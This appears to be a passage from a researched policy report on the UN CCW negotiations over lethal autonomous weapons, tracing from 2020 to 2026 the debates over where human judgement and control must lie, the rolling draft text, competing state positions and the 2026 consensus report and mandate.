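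In a second part, held in four of the five regions, participants reviewed an incident in which an AI system worked as intended but its use still had unintended consequences. They raised concerns about automation bias, especially overreliance on AI when time is short. They wanted users trained before deployment, and they wanted the screen to show commanders the estimated civilian harm and the presence of civilians. They also wanted clear definitions of any figures the software displays. A "success rate" of 90 per cent, for example, could mean that the weapon usually hits the chosen building, or that the chosen building is usually the right target.

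Participants also asked armed forces to document what had influenced each decision. Such records could fill a large gap in the evidence about systems already in use. Project Ploughshares points out that there is little public information on how often people reject recommendations from Lavender and Gospel. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a headquarters examines each proposed target or approves nearly all of them automatically.

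## How have the UN talks answered the question of where human control must lie?

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted, by consensus, a report that calls for "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Earlier drafts placed most of the concrete measures in the planning of an attack, and several governments insisted that "control" need not mean a person supervising the weapon throughout. Ekelhof had urged diplomats to look beyond the operator at the console, and by 2026 many of them did, though it is hard to show that her study with Persi Paoli influenced them.

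### What can be traced to the study

UNIDIR offered the infographic as a framework that "may guide deeper discussion" of human control in the talks. There is little evidence that it did. UNIDIR spoke on 23 September 2020, when the GGE debated "the human element in the use of lethal force", according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020). The group had used that phrase since 2018, so its similarity to the study's title does not show that the study influenced the debate. UNIDIR's director reported references to the institute's work, but these were to the table-top exercises, and the institute has reason to stress its own influence.

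Governments were certainly considering similar ideas. Elizabeth Minor's review for Article 36 (2020) covers 30 commentaries and working papers that states submitted that year. At least 14 of the commentaries mentioned limits on where or for how long a weapon may operate, and at least 14 mentioned technical means such as supervision, recall or self-destruction. The planners in the middle of the iceberg would set such limits. But Minor's review does not mention the infographic, and other sources could explain the resemblance equally well. The joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI proposed the same limits in 2020, and the United States had described confining a weapon to the grounds of a headquarters in 2018.

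UNIDIR's use of scenarios has influenced the talks more visibly than its drawing has. In 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR previewed a field manual for GGE delegates and ran four morning workshops during the group's last session. Delegates worked through realistic situations and answered legal questions about each. The manual's scenarios cover air, land and sea, and include conflicts with armed groups as well as between states, whereas the 2020–2021 exercises covered only land warfare between states.

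### The rolling text of December 2025

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A joint paper by states, published by UNODA (2025), noted "growing convergence" around one phrase in the rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

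The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts, which delegates called boxes. Box III, on the use of the weapons, states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law, and lists five measures that states "should" take. Box IV, on the period before deployment and the rest of the weapon's life cycle, calls for the same judgement and control "across the lifecycle", in a single sentence that does not explain what this would involve at each stage.

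The table sorts the main measures by when people would have to act and applies them to the earlier example of a munition that circles for up to 20 minutes over a square containing a radar and a road.

| Measure | When people act | In the radar strike |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review, testing and training (Box IV) | Before deployment, with a new review after significant changes | The crew know the munition, but not this road. |
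| A responsible chain of command, and a human who assesses the legal obligations | The draft sets no time | A lawyer's review before launch might be enough. |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Planning | One strike on a radar, within 20 minutes and 4 square kilometres. |
| No significant change to the mission parameters without a human | Design, and during the attack if a change becomes necessary | The munition may not extend its own search. |
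| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Execution, if a person deactivates the weapon; otherwise design and planning | A timer would do. |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Planning | The radar is a military object inside the square. |

Deactivation is the only measure that clearly requires a person who can intervene while the weapon is searching, but the wording "and/or" allows a state to install a timer instead. Minor had warned about this kind of substitution in 2020, writing that self-destruction can help to enforce a time limit but is not a principle of control in itself.

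On a generous reading, the radar munition could therefore satisfy every row of the table with nobody watching the road. Two other passages might still rule this out. One requires that those responsible be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and the other prohibits any use whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances. A commander who knew about the road but arranged no way of seeing it might violate both. But the draft does not define "adequately", so one government could accept a quick check at launch where another would want live video.

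The text was stricter in November 2024, when it prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows. By December 2025 it made ensuring human control a task for states and no longer prohibited systems for lacking it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, and cared less about which term the text used for it. It also wanted the group to restore a clause requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible.

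The ban would be superfluous only if no weapon could comply with IHL without human control, since Box III already forbids weapons that cannot comply. If engineers built a munition that recognised buses and turned away from them more reliably than any operator, but gave people no means of controlling it, Human Rights Watch's clause would prohibit it and the December draft might not. The two sides disagree about that case, and better software makes it less hypothetical.

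### The American alternative

At the GGE's session of 2–6 March 2026, the United States tried to remove the word "control" altogether. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

The proposal continued the American argument of 2018 that an operator can control a weapon completely and still exercise no judgement. It also has some basis in IHL, which assesses commanders by what they could reasonably have expected at the time and does not punish them for every bad outcome. But "good faith" describes the commander's state of mind. Someone who sincerely believed that the road was empty would meet that part of the standard, even without any means of checking or of stopping the munition. "Care" might require a check, but the phrase does not specify how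 much checking is enough.

Some delegations objected that IHL treaties do not mention human control. Pakistan answered that the safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet present-day challenges, regardless of the wording of older treaties. The ICRC said the text should restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures.

Varella connects the American position with a domestic dispute a few weeks earlier. The AI company Anthropic did not allow its model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk" when it would not change its terms. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Department of War. Varella quotes wording under which OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires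 human control". If international law does not clearly require human control, the restriction depends on American law and policy, which the government can change. The wording of a Geneva text could therefore affect what such a contract permits, if the United States accepted it as law.

During that week, the number of states supporting negotiations on the basis of the rolling text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, as a group of African states and others joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty, counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, about half of all parties to the convention.

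### "Control and human judgment"

At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" clearly applies only to the judgement. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate about what this change would allow.

Israel supported the new phrase. It had objected to the old one because readers might take it to mean continuous human control of the weapon's operation. It argued that people could exercise judgement through the design of the system, its operating parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom similarly argued that people make legal judgements and then carry them out through measures of control, some of which apply to the machine and some to the people around it. It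 added that concentrating on one point in the weapon's life cycle could mean overlooking the others.

This is close to Ekelhof's reasoning, but the two governments used it for somewhat different purposes. Britain mainly argued that early measures should not be overlooked. Israel also defended weapons that nobody supervises continuously. Ekelhof's work supports the British point more directly, because she did not argue that early decisions are enough.

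Others accepted the new phrase reluctantly. Greece preferred the old order but could agree because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada could agree if the paragraph kept a role for people in deciding how much control the law requires. It thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

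Ireland had proposed edits to strengthen the link between control and human judgement. Singapore objected to wording that people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. It said this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system with seconds to react to an incoming threat, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully.

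The example is strong, but it supports only part of the objection. A crew that cannot stop one interception can still act on its judgement by switching the system off when an airliner enters the area. The radar munition circles for many minutes, which gives somebody time to look at the road. A rule could require the ability to intervene only where the speed of the attack allows it.

The ICRC took a position between these camps. It agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but it held that the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Limits set early could therefore be enough in some places and not in others. The ICRC's March position paper, ICRC (2026), attributes the difficulty to the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike and when.

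The ICRC wanted the list of measures to be a compulsory minimum. It said that the list sets no maximum area or duration, so weakening it further would make it meaningless. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC also asked the group to restore two restrictions that had been dropped from the draft. The first limited the number of engagements, and the second allowed autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature. The second restriction would permit an attack on an air-defence radar but not on a school that soldiers are using as a command post, because the school may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it.

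### What the group adopted

The group nearly missed its deadline. On the Friday evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing a meeting past its official end, and asked delegates to return at 7.30 p.m. They reached agreement overnight. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed, though in this procedure agreement means that nobody objected.

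The report's definition partly answers where the human decision must lie. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating it. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair put on record before the adoption the understanding that a system counts as autonomous if it selects which objects to attack within a category, such as enemy radars. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, that the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves.

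Excluding weapons whose targets people have chosen gives great weight to one decision in the middle of the iceberg. Suppose two identical munitions circle over the square. One is set to hit the radar that analysts have identified, and the other can attack any radar of that type. Both put the bus in the same danger, but on the chair's account only the second would clearly be an autonomous weapon.

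Delegates had seen part of this difficulty. At one stage the draft excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. In a session the UN also transcribed, one delegate objected that the essential question was who determines the target, because a human who has done so has already made the critical judgement. The delegate was right about the identity of the target, but not about the danger to the bus.

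Aurel Sari raises another problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, validate and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Because the definition depends on what a combination of parts can do, it could include equipment that is not a weapon, and states might then have to review that equipment under the rules for new weapons. Sari is unsure whether the group intended this. The definition could bring some AI decision-support software closer to the scope of the talks, since such software may feed targets to an autonomous weapon.

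At the same session, Türkiye limited what it was agreeing to by stating that references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read each "must" in the text as a reminder of obligations a state already has. Other governments did not have to accept this reading, but it is now in the record, and anyone arguing that the report changed nothing can cite it.

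Supporters of a treaty had mixed feelings about the report. A week later, Austria told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The deletions reportedly included human review of targets selected by AI. The December 2025 draft had no clause in those words, but it did call for a human to assess the legal obligations raised by the identification, selection and engagement of targets. Critics also missed the words "predictable" and "reliable", which were already absent in December, before the final session. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress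 but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### From elements to an instrument

The report left the next step to the Review Conference, which meets roughly every five years, and recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

Russia and the United States both say existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It called human control important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. Russia can therefore accept the word "control", which the United States resists, because governments would decide what it requires. In practice, the two positions lead to a similar result.

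Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, and said that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Stop Killer Robots also pressed for negotiations. At the March session, it had said the central task was to prevent the erosion of human decision-making and control as systems become more autonomous. The United Kingdom and China each asked for a mandate that could win broad or mutual agreement, but neither called for a binding treaty in its statement.

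The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, reportedly gave the group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with sessions in March and in August–September 2027. The previous mandate had asked only for elements of an instrument. The legal force of the new instrument is undecided. It could be the protocol that Austria wants or a political document that Türkiye could accept. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

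The talks also still require consensus, so a government that wants the instrument to require that someone can see the road and call off the attack will have to persuade Israel, Singapore and Türkiye, which have already objected to language that could imply continuous control.
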